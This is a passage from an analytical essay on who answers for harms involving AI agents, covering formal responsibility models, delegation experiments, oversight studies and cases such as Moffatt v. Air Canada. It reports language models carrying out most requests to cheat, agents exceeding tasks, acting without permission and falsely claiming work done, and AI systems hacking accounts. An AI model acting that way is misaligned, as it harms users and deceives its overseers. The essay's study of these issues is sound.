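The model contains people and AI agents, and treats both as participants. For each type of outcome, such as a large trading loss, every participant *i* gets a share of the responsibility, *r*ᵢ, between 0 and 1. Tibebu and Shemtaga set four conditions, which they call axioms:

| Axiom | In words | In symbols |
|---|---|---|
| Attributability | Only participants who affected the outcome get a share | If *r*ᵢ > 0, then *c*ᵢ > 0 |
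| Foreseeability bound | A participant's share can't exceed the probability that he, she or it could have given the outcome beforehand | *r*ᵢ ≤ *f*ᵢ |
| Non-vacuity | At least one participant gets a share big enough to matter | *r*ᵢ ≥ τ for at least one *i* |
| Completeness | The shares add up to the whole | Σ*r*ᵢ = 1 |

Here *c*ᵢ is the difference that the participant's action made to the probability of the outcome. The participant's foresight, *f*ᵢ, is the probability of the outcome given that action and what the participant knew at the time. The minimum share, τ, can be any fixed number above zero. It prevents an organisation from claiming accountability by, for example, giving a hundred people 1% of the blame each.

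### How the threshold arises

The proof relies on a measure called compound autonomy, which is an AI agent's executive autonomy multiplied by its epistemic autonomy. Executive autonomy is the probability that the agent does something its human supervisor would not have approved. Epistemic autonomy is the proportion of uncertainty about the agent's beliefs that remains once someone knows the supervisor's beliefs. In one example, an AI system that recommends hospital treatments has an executive autonomy of 0.25 and an epistemic autonomy of 0.70, so its compound autonomy is 0.175.

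The proof applies only where people and AI agents influence one another in a loop. In the hospital, a diagnostic model informs the treatment system, which advises a physician, whose updates go back to the diagnostic model. Let *n* be the number of participants in the smallest such loop, and *A* the lowest compound autonomy of any AI agent in a loop. The argument then has four steps:

1. Some outcomes depend only on the participants in the loop. By attributability, nobody else can have a share of the responsibility for them.
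2. Each participant has to predict what an autonomous agent will do, so nobody's foresight of such an outcome exceeds 1 − *A*.
3. By the foreseeability bound, nobody's share exceeds 1 − *A* either, so the *n* shares add up to at most *n*(1 − *A*).
4. Completeness requires the shares to add up to 1. That is possible only if *n*(1 − *A*) ≥ 1, which means *A* ≤ 1 − 1/*n*.

Tibebu and Shemtaga call 1 − 1/*n* the accountability horizon. Above it, they conclude, responsibility is left over that nobody can fairly bear.

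Their trading example has ten traders and compliance officers and eight AI agents. The smallest loop has three participants, so the threshold is 1 − 1/3, or about 0.667. The total *n*(1 − *A*) works like a budget of responsibility that has to reach at least 1:

| Lowest compound autonomy | Most that one participant can bear | Budget for all three | Left unassigned |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.621 | 0.379 | 1.137 | Nothing |
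| 0.700 | 0.300 | 0.900 | 10% |
| 0.867 | 0.133 | 0.399 | 60.1% |

The hospital, at 0.175, is far below the threshold. In a third example, officials review everything that AI systems produce before acting on it, and nothing goes back to the systems. Tibebu and Shemtaga hold that without a feedback loop, people can divide the responsibility however autonomous the systems are. Above the threshold, they say, audits and oversight boards can't help, and greater transparency helps only by making the agents less autonomous.

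Tibebu and Shemtaga also generated 3,000 random collections of people and agents. They found unassigned responsibility in every collection that had a loop and was above the threshold, and in none below it. This follows from their formula for the unassigned part, 1 − *n*(1 − *A*), which is positive exactly when *A* is above 1 − 1/*n*. They did not simulate traders trying to predict anything. They say that the experiments check only the model's internal consistency, and that testing it on real systems would mean measuring how autonomous deployed agents are.

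### A one per cent risk with no AI

Suppose a man sets off fireworks beside his neighbour's thatched cottage, knowing there is a 1% chance of setting the roof alight, and the cottage burns down. Nobody else was involved, so attributability implies that only he can be responsible. Completeness then requires his share to be 1. But the foreseeability bound limits his share to 0.01, the probability he gave the fire, so 99% of the responsibility belongs to nobody.

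So the second and fourth axioms conflict even when only one person is involved and there is no AI agent or loop. This also refutes the claim that people can always divide responsibility when there is no loop.

The foreseeability bound wrongly treats the chance of a harm as a measure of responsibility for it. Tibebu and Shemtaga base the bound partly on the tort law idea that liability should depend on how likely the defendant is to have caused the harm. But courts estimate that probability after the event, and in the fireworks case it is close to 100%, since everyone knows what started the fire. Tibebu and Shemtaga also appeal to the principle that people are only obliged to do what they can do, but the man could easily have put the fireworks away.

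A more plausible condition would be that people are responsible only for harms they could have seen a real risk of causing. This would excuse someone who couldn't have known of any danger, the case that worried Matthias. But it wouldn't put a numerical limit on anyone's share, so the shares could add up to 1 and the proof would fail.

The conflict extends well beyond the fireworks example. Something has to happen, so each participant's probabilities for all the types of outcome add up to 1. Completeness requires a full unit of responsibility for every type of outcome. If two people face three types of outcome, they have 2 units of foresight between them to cover 3 units of responsibility, so at least one type must receive less than a full unit. They could remove the shortfall by counting "small loss" and "large loss" as a single type, leaving only two types to cover, but whether people can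 be held accountable shouldn't depend on how an analyst sorts the outcomes.

### Predicting without information

The second step of the proof, which limits everyone's foresight to 1 − *A*, is also flawed, because it assumes that people who share little information with an autonomous agent can't assign a high probability to the outcome. Common outcomes are easy to predict without that information. In a desert where it rains one day in a hundred, someone who has never seen a forecast can be 99% sure that tomorrow will be dry.

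The limit even contradicts the laws of probability. Suppose the three participants in the trading loop will either break their daily loss limit or keep to it, and nobody outside the loop can affect which. If the agents' autonomy is 0.700, the proof implies that no participant can give either outcome a probability above 0.30. The two probabilities would then add up to at most 0.60, but they must add up to 1.

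The appendix to *The Accountability Horizon* contains a better formula, which limits a person's foresight to the outcome's base rate (how often it happens anyway) plus an amount that depends on shared information. The main proof leaves out the base rate. When it is included, lack of information limits only how far someone can improve on the base rate. If the traders keep to their loss limit on 95% of days, all three participants can give that outcome a probability of about 0.95, and the budget is 2.85 instead of 0.900. If a disastrous loss has a 1% chance and nobody can predict it better than that, the budget is 0.03 even when the agents have very little autonomy. So whether the axioms conflict depends largely on how rare the outcome is, and serious harms tend to be rare with or without AI.

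### Who gets a share

The first step limits responsibility to the participants in the loop, which leaves out some of the most obvious people to question, such as the manager who set the agents' trading limits and the developers who trained them. Medsker and Virmani made the same complaint about blaming an agent's autonomy.

Tibebu and Shemtaga argue that an outsider's actions don't change the rules by which the loop's participants respond to one another. That may be true, but an outsider can change the conditions under which they apply those rules. A manager who doubles a trading limit affects what the loop does even if every agent follows the same rules. In Tibebu and Shemtaga's example, the 18 participants are densely connected and form 77 loops. It is hard to believe that the 15 participants outside the smallest loop have no effect on it.

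The model also lets AI agents bear shares of responsibility. Suppose the loop consists of one trader and two AI agents, with autonomy at 0.621. This is below the threshold, so under the model the responsibility can be divided. But the trader can bear at most 0.379, so the agents have to bear the other 0.621. Someone who agrees with Bryson that only people can be responsible wouldn't accept that division. If the trader had to bear all the responsibility, the budget would be 1 − *A*, which is below 1 whenever the agents have any autonomy.

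A bank could make the problem disappear by adding another equally autonomous AI agent to the loop. If the smallest loop had four participants instead of three, the budget at 0.700 would be 4 × 0.300, or 1.2, and the bank would be back below the threshold. Thompson's problem of many hands suggests instead that each additional participant makes it harder to find out who was responsible.

### Rules that drop an axiom

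Most legal systems already hold people to account in ways that break one or more of the axioms.

Strict liability is not limited to foreseeable harm. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Theories of the Common Law of Torts*, someone who blasts with dynamite has a duty not to injure others "full stop", however small the risk seemed. Even negligence law doesn't limit liability to what the defendant personally foresaw. The encyclopedia describes a farmer whose neighbours' cottages burned down after he tried to stop a hayrick from catching fire and made the danger worse. The court accepted that he had done his best, but held him liable because a reasonable person would have done better.

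Joint liability drops completeness, the requirement that the parties' shares add up to 1. Under the form called joint and several liability, each defendant is liable for the entire harm, though the victim can't recover more than the total loss, as *Economic Analysis of Joint and Several Liability* explains. If three companies cause $9 million of damage, each may owe the victim the full $9 million until someone pays, so their shares add up to 3.

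These are rules about payment, but moral responsibility doesn't have to add up to 1 either. Ladd had already denied that it is a fixed quantity. Chockler and Halpern's measure of responsibility, in *Responsibility and Blame*, has no fixed total. If a candidate wins a vote 6–5, each of the six supporters could have changed the result and is fully responsible for it, so their responsibility adds up to 6. If the vote is 11–0, each supporter is less responsible. Chockler and Halpern account for what people knew in a separate measure of blame, so they don't need to limit responsibility to the probability of the outcome.

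Collective responsibility drops attributability, at least for individuals, because a group can answer for something that no single member caused. Tibebu and Shemtaga associate this approach with Ubuntu and Confucian ethics, and say that it makes the impossibility "dissolve entirely". But their model also assumes that anyone who had no effect on an outcome had no foresight of it, so even without attributability, the foreseeability bound would still give such people a share of zero. The group itself would have to bear the responsibility, as when a court holds a company liable without identifying the employee at fault.

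Tibebu and Shemtaga see their result as a reason to move accountability from individuals to groups, not to give up on it, and cite joint and several liability as a precedent. They leave the details of a method for groups to a later paper, but such methods already exist. *Blameworthiness in Multi-Agent Settings* (Friedenberg and Halpern, 2019) defines the blame of a group that could have changed the outcome by coordinating. The group's blame can then be divided using the Shapley value, which averages the difference each member makes when added to every possible combination of the others. *Causal Responsibility Attribution for Human-AI Collaboration* (2024) notes the drawback that members who contribute more to a task may receive more of the blame.

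They are less keen on assigning only part of the responsibility. They regard an unassigned 10% as a failure of governance, though they concede that mathematics can't determine how much must be assigned. If 90% were enough, the trading agents could reach an autonomy of 0.700 without a problem.

The theorem does show that people can't always divide all the responsibility for an outcome if nobody's share may exceed the probability they assigned to it. But this is equally true of a man with fireworks, so it doesn't show that artificial agency creates a new problem. Responsibility gaps may still exist, but measuring an agent's compound autonomy wouldn't reveal where they are.

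### Gaps built into a decision procedure

Other formal work gives better reasons to think that sometimes nobody is responsible for an outcome, and it applies to people as much as to machines. *Responsibility Gap in Collective Decision Making* (Naumov and Tao, 2025) counts someone as responsible for an outcome if, at some point, that person could have prevented it whatever anyone else did. Its example is the launch of American nuclear missiles, which the president has to authorise before two officers turn their keys at the same moment. If the missiles are launched, all three people are responsible, because any of them could have prevented it. But if the country is under attack and the president doesn't authorise a strike in return, nobody is responsible for the missiles not being launched. The president couldn't have guaranteed a strike, since either officer might have refused to turn a key,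 and neither officer could have launched the missiles alone.

Naumov and Tao prove that a procedure with two possible outcomes avoids such gaps if and only if it is an "elected dictatorship", meaning that however events unfold, at some point one participant can secure either outcome alone. For example, a dean who can decide a question or pass it to a committee is responsible even for what the committee decides, because the dean could have settled the matter either way. Their companion paper, *Diffusion of Responsibility in Collective Decision Making* (2025), shows that an elected dictatorship is also necessary to prevent two participants from being responsible for the same outcome, at least when participants act in turn and can see what the others have done.

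Braham and van Hees, in *Voids or Fragmentation*, reach a related result with a weaker test of whether people could have made themselves less likely to contribute to the outcome. They prove that only a procedure with a dictator can guarantee both that someone is responsible for every feature of an outcome and that everyone responsible is responsible for the same features. They think it is usually better to accept fragmentation, where people are responsible for different features. For example, a hiring committee might choose Ben, a theorist, over Alice, another theorist, and Charlie, an econometrician. A member who voted for Alice is partly responsible for the department's getting another theorist, but not for its hiring a man.

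Philosophers also disagree about which choices people could reasonably have made. Say a university promotes only lecturers who are good at research, teaching and administration, and a committee of three votes on each criterion separately. Each member thinks the candidate fails just one criterion, and each picks a different one. The candidate wins every vote 2–1 and gets a promotion that all three members oppose. According to Duijf and Van De Putte, the philosopher Philip Pettit and others think procedures like this can leave no member responsible, while Braham and van Hees reply that the members could have voted untruthfully to prevent the result.

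These results make it possible to look for gaps in responsibility before anyone uses a procedure. For example, an AI agent might screen benefit claims and forward the promising ones to an officer, who can approve or refuse them. The officer is responsible for refusing a claim, but nobody is responsible if the agent never forwards it, because the officer didn't get to decide and the agent couldn't have guaranteed approval. The department could close this gap by letting the officer open and decide any claim the agent held back.

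A department could also close the gap, on paper, by letting the agent decide every claim alone. The agent would then be the dictator, and so responsible under the theorem. Naumov and Tao point out that "responsibility gap" has two meanings, and that their theorem doesn't address the one in which whoever would normally be responsible isn't a moral agent. So the theorem can show that a department needs a decision-maker with the power to decide either way, but not that the decision-maker must be a person.

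The formal power to decide is not enough to make even a person responsible. Naumov and Tao describe a man who must draw one of two straws without knowing which is short. One choice guarantees him the long straw, but it would be odd to blame him for not making it, so they add that a responsible person must know how to prevent the outcome. An officer who may reopen any of 10,000 rejected claims, but cannot tell which ones the agent got wrong, is in much the same position.

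## Do people answer for less when they delegate to machines?

Formal models can show who could have prevented an outcome, but finding out whom people blame for it takes experiments and interviews. Researchers have used these to look for three effects that people often confuse: those who delegate to machines may behave worse than they otherwise would, observers may punish them less when something goes wrong, and the staff who supervise a machine may take the blame for failures they had little power to prevent. Any of these could happen without the others. Each can also happen when people delegate to people, so only a study that compares machines with human delegates can show that machines create a new problem.

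### Delegating to a person or to a die

Machiavelli advised princes to leave unpopular measures to others. Bartling and Fischbacher (2012), in *Shifting the Blame*, tested whether this works. Students in Zurich played in groups of four. In each group, a dictator could split 20 points fairly, with 5 each, or unfairly, with 9 each for the dictator and a potential delegate and 1 each for the other two. The dictator could also hand the choice to the delegate. One of the two recipients could then pay a point to take up to seven points from the other players.

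Dictators who chose the unfair split themselves lost an average of 4.27 points to punishment. When they delegated and the delegate chose that split, the dictators lost 1.31 points and the delegates lost 3.96. Dictators seem to have expected this, because 56% of them delegated when the recipients could punish and 17% did when nobody could. Delegating was also the most profitable choice on average. When other students played ten rounds, the share who delegated rose from 53% in the first half to 66% in the second, and the recipients did not start punishing delegators more.

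In another version, dictators could delegate only to a computerised die, which picked the unfair split 40% of the time. Delegating still reduced their punishment for an unfair split, from 4.64 points to 2.98, but the reduction was smaller.

The combined losses of the dictator and the potential delegate are more revealing, because they show whether punishment disappeared or only moved. When the delegate was a person, the two lost about as much after delegation (5.27 points) as when the dictator chose the unfair split directly (5.02), so accountability had moved from one to the other. Delegating to a die reduced their combined losses from 4.99 points to 3.66, so about a quarter of the punishment disappeared, leaving a small gap in accountability.

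Some of that leniency is reasonable, since a dictator who used the die took a 40% risk of an unfair split instead of choosing one. But Bartling and Fischbacher propose a measure of responsibility under which players are responsible for an unfair split to the extent that they made it more likely, and chance is never responsible. By that measure, the dictator bears all the responsibility when the die produces the unfair split, so the recipients were more lenient than the measure implies.

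Like the die, an AI agent has nothing to lose, but it can choose between options, as the student can, for reasons that people can recognise. The experiment therefore doesn't predict how people will treat someone who delegates to an AI agent.

### Delegators who cheat more

Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025), in *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, studied how delegators themselves behave. In their first study, 597 Americans saw ten die rolls and earned a cent for every point reported. The rolls added up to 35, so someone who reported a six every time gained an extra 25 cents. Some participants reported the rolls themselves, while others had to instruct a simple program to report them.

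| Who reported, and how | What the participant did | Honest participants |
|---|---|---|
| The participant | Entered each result | About 95% |
| A program following rules | Said which number to report for each possible roll | About 75% |
| A program trained on examples | Chose one of three sets of past reports, from honest to fully dishonest | About 50% |
| A program pursuing a goal | Set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | About 15% |

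A second study, in which 801 people could choose whether to delegate, produced almost the same percentages among those who did. Köbis and colleagues attribute the pattern to people's discomfort at seeing themselves as cheats. Someone who turns a dial towards profit can leave the details to the program, while someone who writes a rule that reports a roll of one as a six can't avoid knowing what the rule does.

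The 15% may exaggerate the effect, because only one of the dial's seven settings counted as honest. Someone who set it at random would have counted as a cheat six times out of seven. But Köbis and colleagues found the same pattern when they measured how far the reported numbers were from the true ones, so the way they counted cheats can't explain all of the effect.

These two studies compare delegating to a machine with doing the job oneself, so they don't show whether people ask worse things of machines than of other people. To test this, Köbis and colleagues had 390 people write ordinary instructions for both a human and a machine. By the writers' own account, about a quarter of the instructions asked for some cheating, with no clear difference between those for humans and those for machines. In a similar experiment about declaring income for tax, writers wanted machines to declare 82.9%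 of the income and humans 85.0%. That difference is small, though it could add up to a lot of money across a whole tax system.

The large difference was in how often the delegates carried out requests for full cheating. Human delegates carried out only about 25% to 40% of them, even though refusing cost them money. The machines carried out about 60% in the tax experiment and 95% in the die-roll experiment. The models were GPT-4, GPT-4o, Llama 3.3 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which are now old, so current models may refuse more or less often. But the result quantifies O'Keefe and colleagues' worry about replacing a bookkeeper who might refuse to falsify the accounts.

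People give vague instructions to other people as well as to machines. A manager who sets a sales target and doesn't ask how staff met it acts much like someone who turns the dial towards profit. People also choose human delegates to do what they would rather not do themselves. *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma* describes an experiment by Hamman, Loewenstein and Weber in which principals tended to pick the delegates who would give the least away. When Köbis and colleagues let people choose delegates based on the delegates' past reports, people likewise preferred dishonest ones, but they were more willing to pick a fully dishonest machine than a fully dishonest human.

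Delegation doesn't always make people behave worse. In the experiment on the collective risk dilemma, a game in which everyone may lose out unless the group contributes enough, people cooperated more when they delegated to artificial agents. One possible reason is that people who fix a strategy in advance can't abandon it when others start contributing less. In the die-roll experiments, by contrast, delegation made it easier for people to benefit from something they were reluctant to do openly.

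There is good evidence that some ways of instructing a machine encourage cheating, but little evidence that people have worse intentions when they delegate to a machine than to a person. The distinct problem with machines is that they were much less likely than human delegates to refuse to cheat.

### Observers who punish less

*Hiding Behind Machines* (Feier, Gogoll and Uhl, 2022) tested whether delegating to a machine protects people from punishment. At a German university, 149 participants solved logic puzzles that determined whether somebody else got paid. They could rely on their own answers or on a delegate's. For 76 participants the delegate was another participant, and for the other 73 it was an algorithm programmed to make as many mistakes as the people in the room. The person whose payment was at stake could then raise or lower the delegator's earnings by up to €4.

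Participants were generous on average, even after a failure, so "punishment" here mostly means a smaller reward.

| Available delegate | Reward when the person's own answer failed | Reward when the delegate's answer failed | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another participant | €0.73 | €0.83 | €0.10 (p = 0.559) |
| Algorithm | €0.85 | €1.30 | €0.44 (p = 0.041) |

Feier and colleagues conclude that delegators may avoid punishment more easily by using machines than by using people. The evidence for this is weaker than it looks. Only one of the two differences they compare is statistically significant, but that doesn't establish that it is larger than the other, and they report no direct test of whether it is. A rough calculation from their averages and p-values suggests that a gap this large between the two differences would appear about one time in five even if the kind of delegate had no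 effect.

Delegating to a person didn't help here, although it helped a lot in Zurich. This is probably because the Zurich delegates had chosen to enrich themselves, which gave the recipients someone else to resent, whereas a delegate who gets a logic puzzle wrong has only made a mistake.

The participants in Germany didn't try to exploit the machine either. Of those who could delegate to it, 56% did, compared with 46% of those who could delegate to a person, a difference that could easily be due to chance. People mostly delegated when they thought they had done badly on the puzzles, which is a good reason to delegate.

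In *Does AI and human advice mitigate punishment for selfish behavior?* (Leib, Koebis and Soraperra, 2025), observers punished selfish decision-makers more leniently if an adviser had recommended selfishness, and it made no difference whether the adviser was a person or an AI. Observers considered people who had followed an AI more responsible than those who had followed a person. Unlike people who delegate, people who take advice still make the decision themselves, which may be why AI advice reduced punishment no more than human advice did. Together, the two experiments give only weak support to the idea that observers are especially lenient towards people who use machines.

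### Splitting the blame

Real cases usually involve more parties than a delegator and a delegate. In *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, Carro and Lagnado (2026) asked people in Britain and the United States to judge a story in which an AI system hacks into bank accounts. The user either ordered the hacking or only asked the system to make money, in which case the system chose the method. They also swapped the roles, so that an AI gave the instructions and a person did the hacking. Participants rated each party's blame from 0 to 100.

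| Who gave the instruction | Who hacked the accounts | What the instruction was | Blame for the instructor | Blame for the hacker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User | AI | Hack bank accounts | 87 | 47 |
| User | AI | Make money | 50 | 74 |
| AI | Person | Hack bank accounts | 57 | 87 |
| AI | Person | Make money | 26 | 94 |

When an AI follows a user's order to commit a crime, the user escapes little of the blame, perhaps even less than with a human accomplice. Carro and Lagnado point to an earlier study by Cheung and colleagues in which both parties were people, and participants generally saw the one who carried out the act as its cause. When an AI carried it out, participants chose the person who gave the order. Carro and Lagnado suggest that people see an AI under orders as less free to refuse than a person, and experiments by Köbis and colleagues lend some support to that view.

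The user's blame falls from 87 to 50 when the AI chooses the method. The user in that version asked for something innocent and deserves less blame anyway, so the drop isn't enough to show that delegating to an AI lets people escape accountability. No version had one person instructing another, so the experiments can't show whether the user would have been blamed as little for instructing a human employee.

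Two further experiments changed who or what was involved. When the story included a developer who had skipped security testing, participants blamed the user less but judged the AI much as before. When the story instead described the AI as two components, a language model that planned the hack and a tool that carried it out, the user's blame fell from 50 to 28, even though the user had done exactly the same thing. This is worrying if companies describe their products in whatever way suits them, though it also resembles the problem of many hands among people. Carro and Lagnado cite earlier research in which each person seemed less responsible when several had done enough to cause the outcome.

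The participants could blame the AI freely because nobody had to pay. In *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) asked what happens to that blame when a court can't assign it to the AI. They recruited 199 Americans as mock jurors and gave each two cases, such as a fake kidnapping that used a cloned voice. The jurors divided the fault between the victim, the user, the company that deployed the AI and the AI itself. They then learned that an AI can't legally be at fault, and divided the fault again.

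About 36% of the jurors had assigned some fault to the AI in at least one case. One juror had given the victim 10%, the company 40%, the user 35% and the AI 15%. In the second round, the same juror gave the victim 25%, the company 30% and the user 45%. The company's share fell even though the AI's 15% had to be reassigned to the other parties. If a court reduced compensation in proportion to the victim's fault, the change would cost the victim $15,000 on a $100,000 loss.

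Nguyen and colleagues call this blame leakage and measure it in two ways. In the first, the company should take over all of the AI's share. By that standard, blame leaked to the victim or the user in 73% of the 97 judgements that had blamed the AI. In the second, a juror may reasonably increase everyone's share in proportion, and the figure drops to 27%. The lower figure is the better evidence, because the higher one depends on the company answering for everything the AI did, which people dispute. Even the lower figure may include jurors who would have changed their minds anyway, since the study had no group that divided the fault twice without the new rule.

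The jurors' willingness to blame the AI was at most weakly related to how much they thought the AI systems they use can plan or control themselves. This is mild evidence against the idea that people blame software because they imagine it has a mind. One juror wrote that the AI had deleted important business data without checking with anyone, a complaint people would also make about a careless employee. The law normally holds employers liable for an employee's fault, but the jurors had no such rule for the AI.

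### The person nearest the machine

In 2019 the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish named the opposite worry, that people near a machine answer for too much. In a "moral crumple zone", the nearest human operator absorbs the blame when a larger system fails, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the passengers. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) quotes Elish on Air France flight 447, a crash that many people blamed mainly on the pilots. She wrote that "the only possible malfunction, systemically, is the human pilot", because the autopilot had not malfunctioned in any way its certification recognised.

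*Unsafe at any AUC* finds the same pattern in the crash of an Uber self-driving car and in the Chernobyl disaster, where the plant's operators took much of the blame. Chernobyl had no AI, so moral crumple zones are not unique to AI. The concept is also a way of interpreting well-known accidents, and a few such cases can't show how often operators take more blame than they deserve.

Elish's idea is compatible with the finding that machines protect people from punishment, because the two concern different people. Feier and colleagues studied people who chose to delegate, while Elish wrote about people who had to work with a machine that others had designed and bought. In the benefits office, the director who bought the AI agent might escape criticism while the officer who signs off its decisions gets all of it.

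In *From Tool to Agent*, Lee, Lee and Mutlu (2026) interviewed 16 American workers who use AI systems in their jobs. The six doctors still made the final decision and could overrule the software. The five bank employees had to explain loan decisions to customers, even though a system made those decisions and they couldn't overrule it. "I'm the person sitting in front of the customer," one of them said. Another described two friends in very similar situations, only one of whom got a loan. He could only say that he didn't know why and that he was sorry.

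Lee and colleagues call such employees "explainers-of-record". Two branch managers mentioned customers who had gone bankrupt because of medical bills or a natural disaster. The managers thought the system had assessed them wrongly but had few ways to give it that feedback. In Bovens's terms, the bank still has someone to give an account, but that person neither made the decision nor knows the reasons for it. This is the employees' side of what DeBardeleben calls accountability asymmetry.

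The other five interviewees worked in management or had their work organised by software, and some could depart from its recommendations. But an HR director said that choosing something else "feels like the decision that needs defending". This reverses the usual burden, because people have to explain rejecting a recommendation but not following a bad one. It also gives them a reason to defer to the software, a tendency Soltanzadeh had warned about.

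Sixteen interviews can't show how common any of this is. Each arrangement also came mostly from one industry, so the bankers' frustration may have as much to do with banking as with AI. Lee and colleagues didn't speak to customers or to the people who bought the systems. The bankers complained about having to explain decisions, not about being punished for them, so the interviews support only part of Elish's claim.

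Larger studies have found similar results. SmarterArticles' *The Moral Crumple Zone* (2026) describes a field study lasting several years in banking, recruitment and biotechnology, which found that firms expect workers to defend AI decisions they didn't make. When workers stopped learning anything from these discussions, having to justify the AI's answers often became pressure to go along with them. Companies may unintentionally make this worse. The article also reports that most members of an expert panel rejected treating agents as autonomous decision-makers, and that the accompanying advice was to name a human accountable for every decision. This gives a court or a journalist someone to question, but it creates a crumple zone if the named person is a junior employee.

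Clerks have always had to defend policies they didn't write, like the airline employee with the stranded passenger. But an airline clerk can at least read the policy and tell the passenger what it says, while the bankers often had nothing to pass on.

### Whether an overseer can really oversee

The usual answer to these worries is to have a person approve the machine's decisions. *Don't blame me* (Faas, Uth and colleagues, 2026) tested how this affects the person. In the study, 274 people supervised a simulated delivery drone through ten emergencies. Each time, the screen showed six possible actions. One group could choose any of them, while for the other groups a simulated AI blocked some as unsafe, leaving four, two or one. In the last emergency, the drone crashed whatever they did.

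Participants with only one available action felt less responsible for the crash than everyone else. They also felt they had known less and contributed less to causing it. Those with two actions felt about as responsible as those with six. Even those with one action formally had a choice, because they could reject it, but they did so in only about 3% of decisions, and rejecting it wouldn't have saved the drone.

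The result is awkward for anyone who wants oversight to improve safety as well as accountability. The group with one available action made the best decisions. The others felt more responsible but performed worse, and giving them fewer options made no measurable difference until only one was left. A company could also abuse the finding by adding a useless second option, so that its overseers feel responsible for decisions the AI has in effect already made. Feeling responsible doesn't make them responsible, and Faas and colleagues agree that such a false choice shouldn't count as oversight.

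No group in the experiment had a human supervisor who restricted its choices. A junior employee who can only sign off on the boss's decisions would probably feel much the same.

Ben Green's *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (2022) reviews rules that require human oversight. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a framework for making oversight effective, cites Green's review. In *Where is Accountability When Governments Deploy AI?*, Santoro (2026) gives one reason why such policies might fail even if the reviewers are diligent. The reviewer usually arrives after other people have decided what the system should optimise and which data it should use. Santoro uses the term "oversight fallacy" for expecting such a review to preserve accountability.

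Santoro imagines a city whose AI system sends more police patrols to areas with more recorded incidents. The extra patrols record more incidents, so the system sends still more. An official who checks each day's plan may find nothing wrong with it, because every plan follows sensibly from the data. The mistake is in the objective, which the official never reviews. The example is hypothetical, and a city could make the same mistake with a spreadsheet and a human planner. But it does show that someone should review the objective separately from approving the plans.

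AI agents are harder to review than a daily plan because they take many steps and report on their own work. *Babysitting AI Agents* (Mittal, Kim and colleagues, 2026) used 163,487 Reddit posts to classify the ways agents fail their users, such as exceeding the task, taking important actions without permission, or claiming to have done something they hadn't. Mittal and colleagues then asked 73 experienced users about these failures. The failures they considered most severe were also the ones they considered hardest to notice. Users who had never experienced a particular failure thought it harder to notice than those who had.

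These are users' impressions, and most of the larger Reddit communities in the study were about programming. Still, the impressions suggest that approval works best where it matters least. Checking only the finished result can also miss unauthorised actions. Mittal and colleagues cite research by Pochampally and colleagues in which users often regretted delegating when an agent had gone beyond what they authorised, even though they rated its final result a success. Close supervision might catch more, but one Reddit user who watched most of an agent's actions complained that this took several times longer than doing the work alone.

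Employers have the same difficulty with staff, who also hide their worst mistakes. An employer may learn over the years which of them to trust with which tasks, but someone who uses an agent has less time to learn this because developers keep replacing the model.

Meanwhile, people are delegating more. *Babysitting AI Agents* cites an analysis by Anthropic, which found that users delegated a task to its coding agent, Claude Code, in 27% of interactions in January 2025 and 39% in August 2025. These figures don't measure how many of the agent's actions users reviewed or approved. Some users may have read every command before approving it, and others may have approved them all without reading.

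## Do courts, laws and regulators already hold someone to account?

A court might hold a user to their approval of an agent's commands even if they didn't read them. On the continuity view, courts and regulators should be able to deal with a harmful AI system by finding the person or company behind it. In practice they have had little trouble finding a company, but have taken much longer to get an explanation from it or decide whether it did anything wrong.

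### An airline and its chatbot

Jake Moffatt's grandmother died on 11 November 2022. The same day, Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved passengers. It replied that customers who had already travelled could claim the reduction within 90 days of the ticket's issue. The reply linked to a page that ruled out claims after travel. Moffatt spent $1,630.36 on flights between Vancouver and Toronto and applied for the reduction within a week. Air Canada later admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words", but offered only a $200 coupon.

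*Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims decision by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, is probably the clearest ruling in favour of the continuity view. Air Canada argued, without explaining why, that it wasn't liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. Christopher Rivers, who decided the case, wrote that the airline was in effect treating the chatbot as a separate legal entity. He called this "a remarkable submission" and held the airline responsible for everything on its website, whether it came from a chatbot or an ordinary page. Air Canada had to pay $650.88 in damages, or $812.02 with interest and fees.

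Rivers reached this result without learning how the chatbot worked or why it gave the wrong answer, because Air Canada provided no information about it. To succeed in a claim for negligent misrepresentation, Moffatt had to prove that the airline owed a duty of care, that it carelessly made an untrue or misleading statement, and that Moffatt reasonably relied on it and lost money as a result. Rivers found that the airline hadn't taken reasonable care, but he didn't discuss in his reasons how it had tested the chatbot or how often the chatbot made mistakes. Holding the airline liable on this basis comes close, in practice, to liability without fault.

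The decision supports the argument that a tribunal can judge a refused benefit claim without access to the decision-maker's mind. But Moffatt's case was easy because Rivers could compare the chatbot's answer with the airline's own policy page. A tribunal would have no such page for checking an AI agent's conclusion that a woman with a bad back can do desk work. Rivers also relied on the chatbot being "just a part of Air Canada's website", a description that wouldn't fit an agent that negotiates with other companies' agents.

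### The excuse that California ruled out

California's *Assembly Bill No. 316* (2025) bars defendants who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system from arguing that the AI "autonomously caused the harm" alleged by the plaintiff. The law took effect on 1 January 2026, according to the law firm Baker Botts, which calls the prohibition narrow.

Lawmakers acted before any defendant was known to have won with this defence, according to the Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *AB 316* (2025). The analysis gives only one example of an attempt, Moffatt's case, and quotes a BBC report that presents "separate legal entity" as the airline's own phrase, though it was Rivers's description of the airline's argument. Air Canada's actual argument was broader and odder, because it would also have let the airline disown what its human staff told customers. The case is therefore weak evidence that companies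 were seriously trying to blame their software.

AB 316 doesn't create a new right to compensation. Suppose a Californian landlord lets an AI agent control the heating in a block of flats. To save money, the agent turns the heating off on a cold night, and an elderly tenant becomes ill. If she sues for negligence, she still has to prove that the landlord failed to take ordinary care and that the cold made her ill. The landlord can't reply that the agent acted by itself, but AB 316 leaves these other arguments open:

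- the tenant was already ill, so the cold didn't cause her illness
- nobody could have foreseen that the agent would turn off the heating
- somebody else, such as the agent's developer, was more at fault

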